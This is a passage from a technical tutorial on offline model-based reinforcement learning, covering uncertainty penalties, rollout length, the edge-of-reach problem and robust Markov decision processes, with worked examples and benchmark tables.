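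With γ = 0.99, this λ is 99. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward of 1. The bound is correct, but it makes almost every policy look worthless.

The Wasserstein distance gives a more usable penalty. When the model and the environment are both deterministic, it is the distance between the predicted next state and the true one, so a small error adds only a small penalty. The multiplier is then the steepest rate at which the policy's value can change between neighbouring states. This assumes that the rate has a limit, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues say is generally impossible to verify. For a robot about to fall, the rate may be enormous. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, still rely on this assumption to derive the same bound for a planning method, which also discards simulated trajectories with high average uncertainty.

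### A guarantee relative to every other policy

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy π meets in its model rollouts. Yu, Thomas and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[\,J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi)\,\big].$$

The real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of any other policy π. The penalised return of π is at most 2λε(π) below its real return, because the model may undervalue π by up to λε(π) and the penalty subtracts another λε(π).

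Suppose a slow shuffle has a real return of 100 and a penalty, 2λε, of 4. A longer stride has a real return of 130 and a penalty of 20, and a sprint has a real return of 300 and a penalty of 250. Subtracting the penalties leaves 96, 110 and 50, so the learned policy must have a real return of at least 110, whichever gait it uses.

The model learned from the behaviour policy's data, so it should have little uncertainty about what that policy does. The learned policy should therefore do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. This guarantee is of little use for sprinting, the best gait. The penalty for sprinting depends on the estimated uncertainty, so it stays at 250 even if the model predicts sprinting perfectly.

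### From the proof to a working algorithm

The proof requires a u that is never smaller than the true error. MOPO uses the maximum predicted standard deviation, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed to meet this requirement. This estimate missed the invented steep tilt entirely. Even a high rank correlation with the true error would not be enough, because the bound has to hold for every state and action the policy reaches.

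When u is a heuristic, the theoretical value of λ gives little guidance in practice. λ should be larger if u understates the model's errors and smaller if u overstates them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues mostly tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, with rollouts of one or five steps, and reported the best final performance for each dataset. Choosing settings this way requires testing policies in the real simulator, which someone with only a dataset can't do.

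MOPO also did not always match the performance in the data it learned from. On D4RL's medium-expert data for Hopper, it scored 23.7, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0 and a policy that imitated the recorded actions scored 111.9.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues also compared different penalties on four tasks. Two use D4RL's medium-replay data. In the other two, the robot must do something different from what the dataset shows. A HalfCheetah with data from running must jump as high as it can, and a four-legged Ant with data from running straight ahead must run at an angle of 30 degrees. The disagreement penalty uses the largest distance between one member's mean and the average of all the means. The true-error penalty uses the model's actual error, measured in the simulator, to show what a perfect estimate would achieve. The table shows average returns and standard deviations across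 six training runs.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Maximum predicted σ | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

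On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, the heuristic penalties made the runs more consistent but hardly changed the average. They mattered far more on the two tasks that require the robot to behave in ways its data doesn't cover. The benefit on the jumping task is hard to estimate because the unpenalised runs varied so much. MBPO, which is essentially MOPO without the penalty, averaged 2,971 on that task in separate runs. On the Ant task MBPO averaged only 14, so the penalty clearly helped there.

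Using the true error as the penalty improved the HalfCheetah result by only 9% and did no better than the heuristic on the jumping task. Better uncertainty estimates might therefore help less than expected, and penalties may work partly for another reason, connected with short rollouts.

Even with the penalty, the policy could not move arbitrarily far from the data. When the Ant had to run at 30 degrees, MOPO beat the best recorded trajectory, which scored 2,312 on the new reward. At 45 degrees MOPO scored 2,571, below the best recorded trajectory's 3,169, and at 60 and 90 degrees it failed.

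### Ending the rollout at a threshold

MOPO's penalty grows gradually with uncertainty. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. It trains four models and computes the largest pairwise difference between their predictions. If that difference is below a threshold, the agent receives the full reward. Otherwise, the rollout moves to an artificial halt state that it can never leave, where every further step gives a reward of −κ. In the paper's analysis, κ equals R, the largest possible size of a reward, so halting is as bad as receiving the worst possible reward at every later step.

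Under a gradual penalty, the robot can spend a step or two in a posture the model is uncertain about if that leads to high reward. In MOReL, a single unknown step ends the rollout, but disagreement just under the threshold carries no penalty, so a long rollout can accumulate many small errors.

The guarantee for MOReL depends on how soon the best policy would do something unknown. If it does so after T steps, the learned policy may fall short of it by

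$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{T},$$

plus terms for errors in the known region, for the starting states and for imperfect optimisation. With γ = 0.99, this comes to 121R if the best policy reaches unknown territory after 50 steps, and only 1.3R if it does so after 500. The whole range of possible returns is 200R. Kidambi and colleagues also construct an environment in which every offline algorithm loses nearly as much as their bound allows, so some of this loss comes from missing data and no better algorithm could avoid it.

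In their experiments, optimising in the learned model without any guard worked well at first, but real performance on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall sharply after a few hundred policy updates. With the halt state, the real return rose steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never went far above it, as the theory predicts.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on the twelve D4RL datasets for the three standard robots, compared with 36.6 for MOPO, although MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah datasets. The two methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy, so we can't tell from these scores whether a threshold is better than a gradual penalty.

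*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder variant that ends the rollout with zero further reward instead of a large negative one. This is pessimistic only where the agent could expect a positive return by continuing. If every step gives a negative reward, as when a robot must reach a goal quickly, the agent would have an incentive to end the rollout early.

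### Penalising disagreement about value

MOPO and MOReL both measure uncertainty about the next state, but G in the derivation is a difference in *value*. If the ensemble's predictions differ on the position of the robot's swinging arm, the robot's future return may hardly change. But if they differ slightly on the robot's tilt when it is close to falling, the rest of the episode may depend on which prediction is right.

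*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MOBILE, a method that penalises disagreement about value. For each state and action, MOBILE samples possible next states s′ from the ensemble and computes the usual target for the Q-value, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), for each one. It then lowers the target in proportion to the spread of these numbers. This spread was much closer to the real error in the target than earlier measures were, and MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most D4RL and NeoRL tasks.

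The spread still depends on learned Q-values, which may be wrong in unfamiliar states. If every ensemble member predicts the same knee glide, their values for it also match, and the penalty is close to zero. *VIPO* proposes using values earlier, as an extra training signal for the dynamics model, because heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable.

Sampling also makes the penalty noisy. In *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) argue that a noisy estimate needs a larger safety margin, which restricts the policy more than necessary. MOBILE uses ten samples, whereas Akgül and colleagues treat the next state as a normal distribution and approximate, layer by layer, the mean and variance of the Q-network's output. Policies trained this way learned faster than MOBILE's and ended up performing about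 as well.

Akgül and colleagues also show how weak a formal guarantee can be. Their bound on the loss from a sampled penalty includes the largest reward per step divided by 1−γ, which for HalfCheetah is about 11.7/0.01 = 1,170, multiplied by twice the episode length. For 1,000 steps, this product is about 2.3 million before the remaining factors are included, whereas an expert's return on this task is about 12,000.

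### Lowering values without estimating uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, drop the uncertainty estimate altogether. They train Q-values on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, while pushing down the Q-values of states and actions from model rollouts and pushing up those from the dataset. For a given state and action, let d be their frequency in the dataset, ρ their frequency in the policy's rollouts, and f the share of real data in the mixture. If the simulated part of the mixture comes from the same rollouts, each update lowers the Q-value by

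$$\beta\,\frac{\rho-d}{f\,d+(1-f)\,\rho},$$

where β sets the strength of the conservatism. Take f = 0.5. If a state and action are three times as common in the rollouts as in the dataset, their Q-value falls by β. If they are three times as common in the dataset, it rises by β. If they never occur in the dataset, the formula gives 2β, however accurate the model's prediction is.

COMBO can therefore lower the value of the knee glide even when all the ensemble members agree on it, which a penalty on disagreement can't do. But the formula lowers the value of a longer stride just as much, even if the model predicts that stride correctly. The formula treats every state and action separately, whereas a neural network gives similar inputs similar values, so in practice a stride close to recorded ones should lose less value.

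Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with β large enough, COMBO's average Q-value at the start of an episode is a lower bound on the true average. In their experiments, COMBO scored 5,309 on the HalfCheetah jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. A robot arm trained with COMBO on data about opening a door closed it in 98% of attempts, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL.

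They suggest that poor uncertainty estimates limited the older methods, and show that the maximum predicted variance was a poor guide to the true error on the jumping and angled-running tasks. Lu and colleagues consider the cause unclear, because the difference could also come from implementation details or from a general limitation of penalised models. In the MOPO ablation, a penalty based on the *true* error reached only 3,819 on the jumping task, far below COMBO's score, which also suggests that poor estimates were not the only cause.

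### How a penalty becomes excessive

Suppose a familiar action is worth 5, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the model predicts that an unfamiliar action is worth 8, with an uncertainty of 1. After the penalty, they score 5 − 0.1λ and 8 − λ.

| λ | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | unfamiliar |
| 1 | 4.9 | 7.0 | unfamiliar |
| 3.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | tie |
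| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | familiar |

When λ is above about 3.3, the agent takes the familiar action. Compared with taking the unfamiliar action, it gains 2 if that action is really worth 3 and loses 2 if it is really worth 7.

If the true worth is 3, the prediction is 5 too high, and λ must be at least 5 for the penalised score to be a lower bound. If the true worth is 7, λ = 1 is enough, and with that weight the agent correctly takes the unfamiliar action. As with the two-armed slot machine, the agent can't tell from the dataset which weight is right. Setting λ = 5 gives a valid lower bound in both cases, but makes the agent choose the worse action if the true worth is 7.

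The penalties add up over many steps. Suppose the robot has to cross an unfamiliar stretch to reach a place worth 20 more than where it is now, and each step carries a penalty of 1.5. Ignoring discounting, the crossing looks worthwhile if it takes 13 steps, for a total penalty of 19.5, but not if it takes 14. Keeping rollouts short does not prevent this, because bootstrapping passes the penalties back from one Q-value to the next.

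The real errors may add up much more slowly than the penalty. In the exact formula for Ĵ − J, G can be positive or negative, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The penalty replaces G with an upper bound on its absolute value, so nothing cancels. If the model is off by 1 in a random direction at each of 100 steps, the total error is typically around 10, but a penalty that covers the error at every step adds up to at least 100. But optimisation favours policies whose returns the model overestimates, so the errors will cancel less for the policies that matter most.

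The same λ can also give a mild or severe penalty, depending on how u is measured. For the invented steep tilt, with λ = 1, the penalty is 0.1 under the maximum predicted standard deviation, 1.23 under the ensemble standard deviation and 3.0 under the largest pairwise difference. Adding members to the ensemble raises the measures that take a maximum, and changing the units of the reward alters how much a given penalty matters. Even two measures that rank states almost identically can spread their values differently. Lu and colleagues found that the large values of MOPO's measure were bunched together near the top of its range, which makes it harder to tell moderately doubtful predictions from the worst ones. A value of λ from one paper is therefore a poor starting point for a method that uses a different measure.

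Finally, a penalty can fall on correct predictions. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector labels a state and action unknown when it can't guarantee the model's accuracy, even though the model may be accurate there. Similarly, a model that has learned the randomness of the loose gravel exactly has no error, so the derivation calls for no penalty. But under MOPO's measure, the robot still loses reward at every step on the gravel and may take a long detour to avoid it.

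## Choosing how long to run the model

MOPO's rollouts last one or five steps, on tasks that last a thousand. Most offline methods keep rollouts about that short because, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the model's errors compound and make a rollout less realistic the further it runs from states in the data. The usual advice is therefore to run many short rollouts, each starting from a real state, as the MBPO loop does.

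Short rollouts also introduce error, however, because the agent has to estimate everything that happens after the last step. On the standard benchmarks, errors in that estimate can do more harm than errors in the model.

### Where the advice comes from

Janner and colleagues derived a bound that weighs the length of a rollout against the model's error. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, and r_max the largest reward. Then the real return satisfies

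$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J_k(\pi)-2r_{\max}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\Big],$$

where J_k(π) is the return from following the old policy in the real environment up to some state and then the new policy for k steps in the model.

The first term in the brackets shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts reflect more of the new policy's behaviour. The other term adds the model's error once per step. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps reduces the sum as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, but only 11 if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, the sum is smallest when the model isn't used at all.

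An earlier version of the bound always gave that last answer. It used the error on the old policy's states and allowed for the change of policy by adding 2ε_π, which already exceeds ε_π. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grows. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and tested the model on the states each new policy visited. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This measurement can't be repeated in offline learning because it needs data from the new policy.

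The bound also doesn't specify how the agent learns what happens after step k, which it must take into account. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the error in cumulative reward grows with the expected length of the rollouts. This favors short rollouts, but at the shortest lengths the policy ignores future rewards. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a chain of states in which the best policy over a shortened horizon is arbitrarily bad over the full episode. For example, a walking robot that counted only the next five steps might throw itself forward and fall on the sixth. In practice, methods run the model for a few steps and use a Q-value for the rest.

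### States at the edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this combination can fail even when the model is perfect. Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most one metre per step. The dataset covers positions 0 to 10, and rollouts last three steps.

1. The robot can reach position 13 only by starting at 10 and moving forward three times, so it only ever arrives there at the end of a rollout. Position 13 appears in the simulated data as a next state, but never as a state from which the robot acts.
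2. Bootstrapping uses the Q-value at 13 to update the one at 12, but no update ever corrects the value at 13.
3. The Q-network still outputs a number for 13. Say it outputs 1,000 where the truth is 50. Leaving rewards aside, moving forward from 12 now looks worth 990, from 11 about 980, and from 10 about 970.
4. The policy favours high Q-values, so it heads for 13, and more rollouts end there.
5. A neural network gives similar inputs similar outputs, so raising the value at 12 tends to raise the value at 13 as well. The next round of updates starts from a higher number.

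Nothing in this loop brings the values back down. If the network's estimate at 13 had been too low, the robot would have stayed away, so the errors that survive are the harmful overestimates, as in the winner's curse. In online learning, the robot would go to 13, try a few actions there and learn its actual value.

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. Such states are likely to exist when rollouts are much shorter than episodes and the starting states cover only part of the environment. In model-free offline methods, updates need Q-values for actions that don't appear in the dataset. Simulated rollouts solve that problem by trying the current policy's actions in the model, but they leave a similar problem with states, because updates need Q-values at edge-of-reach states and the rollouts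 end before trying any action there.

To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which an agent moves around a plane. They trained the agent with the exact dynamics, but with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Returns rose for about 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to head for places it had no experience of, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved to an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards. When the researchers corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

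### Replacing the learned model with the true one

Sims and colleagues then ran the standard offline procedure on the D4RL robot tasks, replacing the learned model with the real simulator and keeping the rollouts short. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty is zero, and methods such as MOPO and MOBILE become the same algorithm. If model error were the only problem, scores should rise.

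The table gives normalised scores averaged over six training runs. The last column shows RAVL, the researchers' remedy, which applies caution to Q-values instead of dynamics.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
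| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Five of the nine scores collapsed and two more fell by a fifth or more. HalfCheetah's scores barely fell on two of its datasets. A plausible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that HalfCheetah episodes never end early, whereas Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so pursuing an overestimated value lowers their scores much more.

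With the learned model and no penalty, Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, Q-values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step. The rewards in the model's rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. On Hopper medium-replay, for example, the model's reward was 2.37 and the true reward was 2.44, and on Walker2d medium-expert both were 3.96. So the inflation came from the Q-values at the ends of the rollouts, not from rewards invented by the model.

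Anyone with a perfect simulator would run full episodes in it, and most of the problem would disappear, so the test doesn't show that better models are bad for the agent. It is informative because it changes the model but not the rollout length, as happens when a practitioner swaps in a better model and keeps the old settings. On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also gradually blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even with penalty weights from 1 to 200.

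### RAVL: caution about values

Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL, drops the uncertainty penalty and trains N Q-networks, usually ten. Each one learns from the lowest estimate in the group:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Taking the minimum estimate from several value networks applies the ensemble idea to values. Where the rollouts supply plenty of training data, the networks give similar estimates, so taking the minimum changes little. If the estimates range from 49 to 51, for example, the minimum is 49. At position 13, where no update ever constrains the estimates, they might range from 20 to 1,000, and the target becomes 20. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too alike.

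Researchers had already used this minimum in model-free offline learning, where it penalises actions that differ from the behaviour policy's. With simulated rollouts, the training data includes the current policy's actions, so the minimum mainly penalises states that the rollouts can reach but not continue from. The robot may then adopt a new stride without a penalty, as long as the stride doesn't lead directly to one of those states.

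With learned models and no estimate of their uncertainty, RAVL averaged 77.3 on the twelve D4RL datasets for the three robots, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. On a set of tasks with camera images, RAVL averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it builds on. Most of that improvement came on the medium and medium-expert data, where coverage is narrower. For the image tasks, however, the researchers kept a penalty on disagreement between the dynamics models, because removing it made the results worse.

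Sims and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that edge-of-reach errors dominate on the standard benchmarks because the learned models there are highly accurate. Where the model is poor, model errors and edge-of-reach errors can occur together, and how to balance the remedies is an open question.

### Why longer rollouts reduce overestimation

A different remedy is to make the untrained Q-value matter less. If the agent runs its updates along a rollout of H steps, its estimate for the starting state becomes

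$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{t+j}\;+\;\gamma^{H}\,Q(\hat s_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where the hats mark the model's predictions. The sum contains predicted rewards, and only the last term is bootstrapped. Ni and colleagues extend an argument by Sims and colleagues to show that an error ε in that last Q-value contributes at most γᴴε to the error at the start. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.95 at 5 steps, 0.53 at 64 and 0.08 at 256. If the Q-value at the end is 1,000 too high, the estimate at the start is 951 too high after 5 steps and 76 too high after 256.

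States near the end of a long rollout still receive most of the error, but many of them also occur early in other rollouts, which correct that error. Longer rollouts also leave fewer states at the edge, because the agent can act in every state it can reach before the last step.

Longer rollouts accumulate more model errors, as the usual advice warns. If each prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong, as before, the share of rollouts still correct after H steps is 0.99ᴴ. The untrained Q-value at the end of the rollout is discounted by the same factor, so running the model for 256 steps reduces its weight to 8% but also leaves only 8% of rollouts free of errors. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, describe this trade-off as the central dilemma of the approach.

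The two kinds of error differ in size, though. If the model predicts the wrong state, the reward is usually wrong too but still of ordinary size, perhaps 3 instead of 2, and some of these errors cancel out. A Q-value that no update corrects can grow without limit. This is a reason to prefer the model's errors, as long as its predictions stay within a sensible range.

Park and colleagues run the model for longer by making fewer predictions. Their model takes a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and predicts the state at its end. Each prediction feeds into the next, and with chunks of ten actions, a 100-step rollout needs ten predictions instead of a hundred. To choose a chunk, the agent draws several candidates from a network that imitates the dataset's action sequences and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This keeps the model on familiar inputs, so the method needs no uncertainty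 penalty, and its rollouts can cover more than 100 steps. On long manipulation tasks with up to 100 million recorded transitions, it performed best among the offline model-based methods tested. The method is still conservative, however, because the agent can only combine action sequences like those in the data.

### Stopping where the models disagree

A fixed length gives every rollout the same number of steps, although the model may be reliable for hundreds of steps from one posture and only three from another. Several methods therefore stop a rollout when the model becomes uncertain. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) does this in online learning by modifying MBPO's rollouts. According to Ni and colleagues, its rollouts still never exceed 10 steps, and comparable offline methods cap theirs at 5 and 16.

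Ni and colleagues remove the cap. They compute the ensemble disagreement for every state and action in the dataset and choose a quantile ζ of these values as the threshold. With ζ = 0.9, 10% of the recorded steps exceed the threshold. With ζ = 1.0, the threshold is the largest value in the dataset. A rollout ends as soon as its disagreement exceeds the threshold or the episode ends.

If simulated steps were as uncertain as recorded ones, a rollout would last about 1/(1−ζ) steps on average, which is 10 for ζ = 0.9 and 1,000 for ζ = 0.999, so a threshold that seems lenient can be very strict. In the experiments, ζ = 0.9 produced rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps, which are the lengths other methods fix in advance.

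Unlike MOReL's halt state, this stop carries no punishment. The simulation ends, and a Q-value estimates the remaining return. The uncertainty estimate only has to separate severe errors from ordinary ones, which is less than an uncertainty penalty requires. If the estimate were always ten times too small, the rollouts would still stop at exactly the same points, because the threshold would shrink with it.

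Long rollouts also need a network whose predictions can't grow without limit. Ni and colleagues use layer normalisation, which rescales the network's d internal features at every step so that their length is always √d. The network adds a weighted sum of these features to the current state, with weights W. The predicted state can therefore move by at most √d‖W‖ per step, and by at most H√d‖W‖ in H steps, though it can still be wrong within that limit. Without normalisation, errors exploded in the worst 5% of rollouts in 16 of 18 tests, and in the median rollout in 12. With normalisation, neither exploded in any test.

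*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) applies a stopping rule while training the model itself. During training, the model predicts ahead from its own predictions, and each rollout stops when the ensemble disagrees too much. For a four-legged robot, this needed 72% fewer simulated steps than always predicting 32 steps ahead, and reduced the error over 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. A model trained mostly on 8-step predictions was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so a model meant for long rollouts should also be trained on them.

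### How much the length matters

Ni and colleagues varied the threshold and also tried fixed lengths, both without an uncertainty penalty. The table gives average normalised scores on D4RL, with four datasets per robot.

| Rollouts | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ζ = 1.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 90.1 | 80.1 |
| Threshold ζ = 0.999 | 72.4 | 58.7 | 77.6 | 69.6 |
| Threshold ζ = 0.99 | 70.9 | 25.3 | 39.0 | 45.1 |
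| Threshold ζ = 0.9 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| Fixed, 256 steps | 74.4 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 70.6 |
| Fixed, 10 steps | 62.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| Fixed, 3 steps | 35.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 14.8 |

Where scores collapsed, the estimated Q-values were far above the returns the policies achieved. Hopper and Walker2d were affected much more than HalfCheetah, as they were with the true model. At ζ = 1.0, a quarter of the rollouts typically ran longer than a threshold that ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. A fixed length of 256 steps achieved most of the benefit, so on these robots the length of the rollouts matters more than knowing exactly where to stop each one.

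As the threshold tightened, the NeoRL average fell just as steeply, from 64.7 to 16.7. The AntMaze average fell less, from 43.2 to 32.7, but in one of the smallest mazes the strictest threshold gave the best score, 86.0 compared with 66.1.

These results don't show that short rollouts are bad in general. The researchers tuned the other settings for ζ = 1.0 and left them unchanged when they shortened the rollouts. MOBILE, which uses short rollouts and a penalty, scores 80.0 on the same twelve datasets, practically the same as the 80.1 here. Ni and colleagues' algorithm also includes some caution about values, since each target uses the lower of two Q-values drawn from ten. With a standard soft actor-critic, which also takes the lower of two Q-values but has only two networks, the average at ζ = 1.0 falls to about 70, so the larger group of networks helps somewhat. At ζ = 0.9, however, a minimum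 over two is far from enough with either algorithm, while RAVL, which takes the minimum over all its networks, works with short rollouts.

### Rereading the penalty results

Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties have mostly worked by accident. The penalties tend to be larger far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so the penalties lower the values that would otherwise explode. This would explain why, in MOPO's own comparison, a penalty based on the model's true error did little better than one based on a crude estimate. But the direct evidence for the overlap is modest. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's Q-values was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on the three datasets they examined.

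Model exploitation is still a real problem. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned from complete games inside the model, without Q-values, and still found a way to stop the fireballs. The argument also applies less well to MOReL. Its rollouts can last up to 500 steps, as Ni and colleagues note, and its halt state replaces the doubtful Q-value with a known bad outcome. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that when a penalty improves a method with short rollouts on D4RL, the improvement is not evidence that the model's errors were the main problem, or that the penalty measures them well.

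This affects how to set the penalty weight. With rollouts of one to five steps, a weight tuned for the best score must also limit the Q-values at the edge. It may therefore be much larger than the model's errors justify, and the robot loses reward for strides that the model predicts correctly. A better model lowers the penalty, which can bring the overestimation back. With rollouts of hundreds of steps, the penalty no longer has to limit those Q-values, but the policy has far more room to exploit an error that all the ensemble members share. If they all predict the knee glide, no threshold stops it, and the robot can glide for the whole rollout. Ni and colleagues report that ADM-v2, which simulates full episodes of 1,000 steps, benefits most from this length when the penalty is strong, and can do worse with very long rollouts when the penalty is weak.

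Q-values can be checked against their theoretical maximum without access to the real environment. For example, if no reward exceeds 10 and γ is 0.99, no true Q-value can exceed 1,000. Estimates far above that limit suggest that the error comes from the bootstrapped value at the end of the rollout, and the remedy is longer rollouts or more conservative value estimates. Plausible Q-values don't rule out that the policy is exploiting errors in the model.

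## Optimising for the worst plausible model

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward where the model may be wrong but leaves the model's predictions of where the robot ends up unchanged. One can instead keep every model that fits the data reasonably well and choose the policy whose lowest return across those models is highest. Researchers call this collection of models the uncertainty set and this goal the worst-case objective. The reward penalty is a softer form of the same idea. If the walking robot's data fit both a model in which it can glide on its knee and one in which it falls over when it tries, a policy chosen for the worst case avoids the glide.

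### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard formal version is the robust Markov decision process. It is an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the agent knows only that the transition probabilities P lie somewhere in an uncertainty set 𝒫. If J(π, P) is the return of policy π under P, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;J(\pi,P).$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the member of 𝒫 that gives this policy the lowest return. If there is a 95% chance that 𝒫 contains the true probabilities, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's real return is no lower than its worst-case return, because a true environment that belongs to 𝒫 can't be worse for the policy than the worst member of 𝒫.

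A common way to build the set is to estimate the transition probabilities from the data and allow each estimate a margin of error, which is narrower where there are more observations. If the errors in different states and actions are unrelated, the agent can find the best policy by repeating one update in every state until the values settle:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

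Here 𝒫(s, a) contains the next-state distributions p that the set allows after action a in state s. The minimum over p is the only difference from the ordinary update.

Suppose a shuffle always leads to a state worth 94. A long stride leads to a state worth 100 with an estimated probability of 95%, and otherwise to a fall worth 0. If we ignore immediate rewards and discounting, the stride has an expected value of 95, so the robot takes it. But if the true probability could be as low as 92%, the stride's value under the robust update is 92, so the robot shuffles instead.

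### Rectangularity and what it costs

Researchers call an uncertainty set rectangular if the adversary can choose the error for each state and action separately. The set then contains every combination of the permitted errors, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. A looser version keeps errors independent across states but allows them to be linked between actions in the same state. The best policy may then have to randomise between actions.

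Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Grand-Clément proves this with a network of places in which the agent earns a reward only at its starting point. The adversary picks the routes and tries to keep the agent away for as long as possible, but its choices are linked because the probabilities of arriving at each place must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. The longest possible absence is then a tour that visits every other place exactly once before returning. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem.

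A cleverer choice of set doesn't avoid this in general. The notes also prove that the robust update gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set, together with all mixtures of its members, is rectangular across states.

The drawback of rectangularity is that it allows every error to take its worst value at the same time. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with an estimated success rate of 95% and a lower limit of 92%. The estimated chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰ = 60%, but the worst-case chance is 0.92¹⁰ = 43%. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too high, and the ten estimates come from separate data, the chance that all ten true rates lie below their limits is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With independent errors of this size, there is a 95% chance that the overall success rate is above roughly 54%.

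A strict guarantee requires even wider margins. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95% probability, each must hold with about 99.5% probability. This lowers the limit for each step to roughly 90.3% and the worst-case chance of completing the task to 36%.

But errors in a learned model are often not independent. If all ten steps are on the same patch of ice and the model misjudges how slippery it is, it makes the same mistake ten times. The 43% is then a realistic possibility, with about a 5% chance that things are that bad or worse. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so its errors are probably between fully independent and fully shared.

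### Linking the errors

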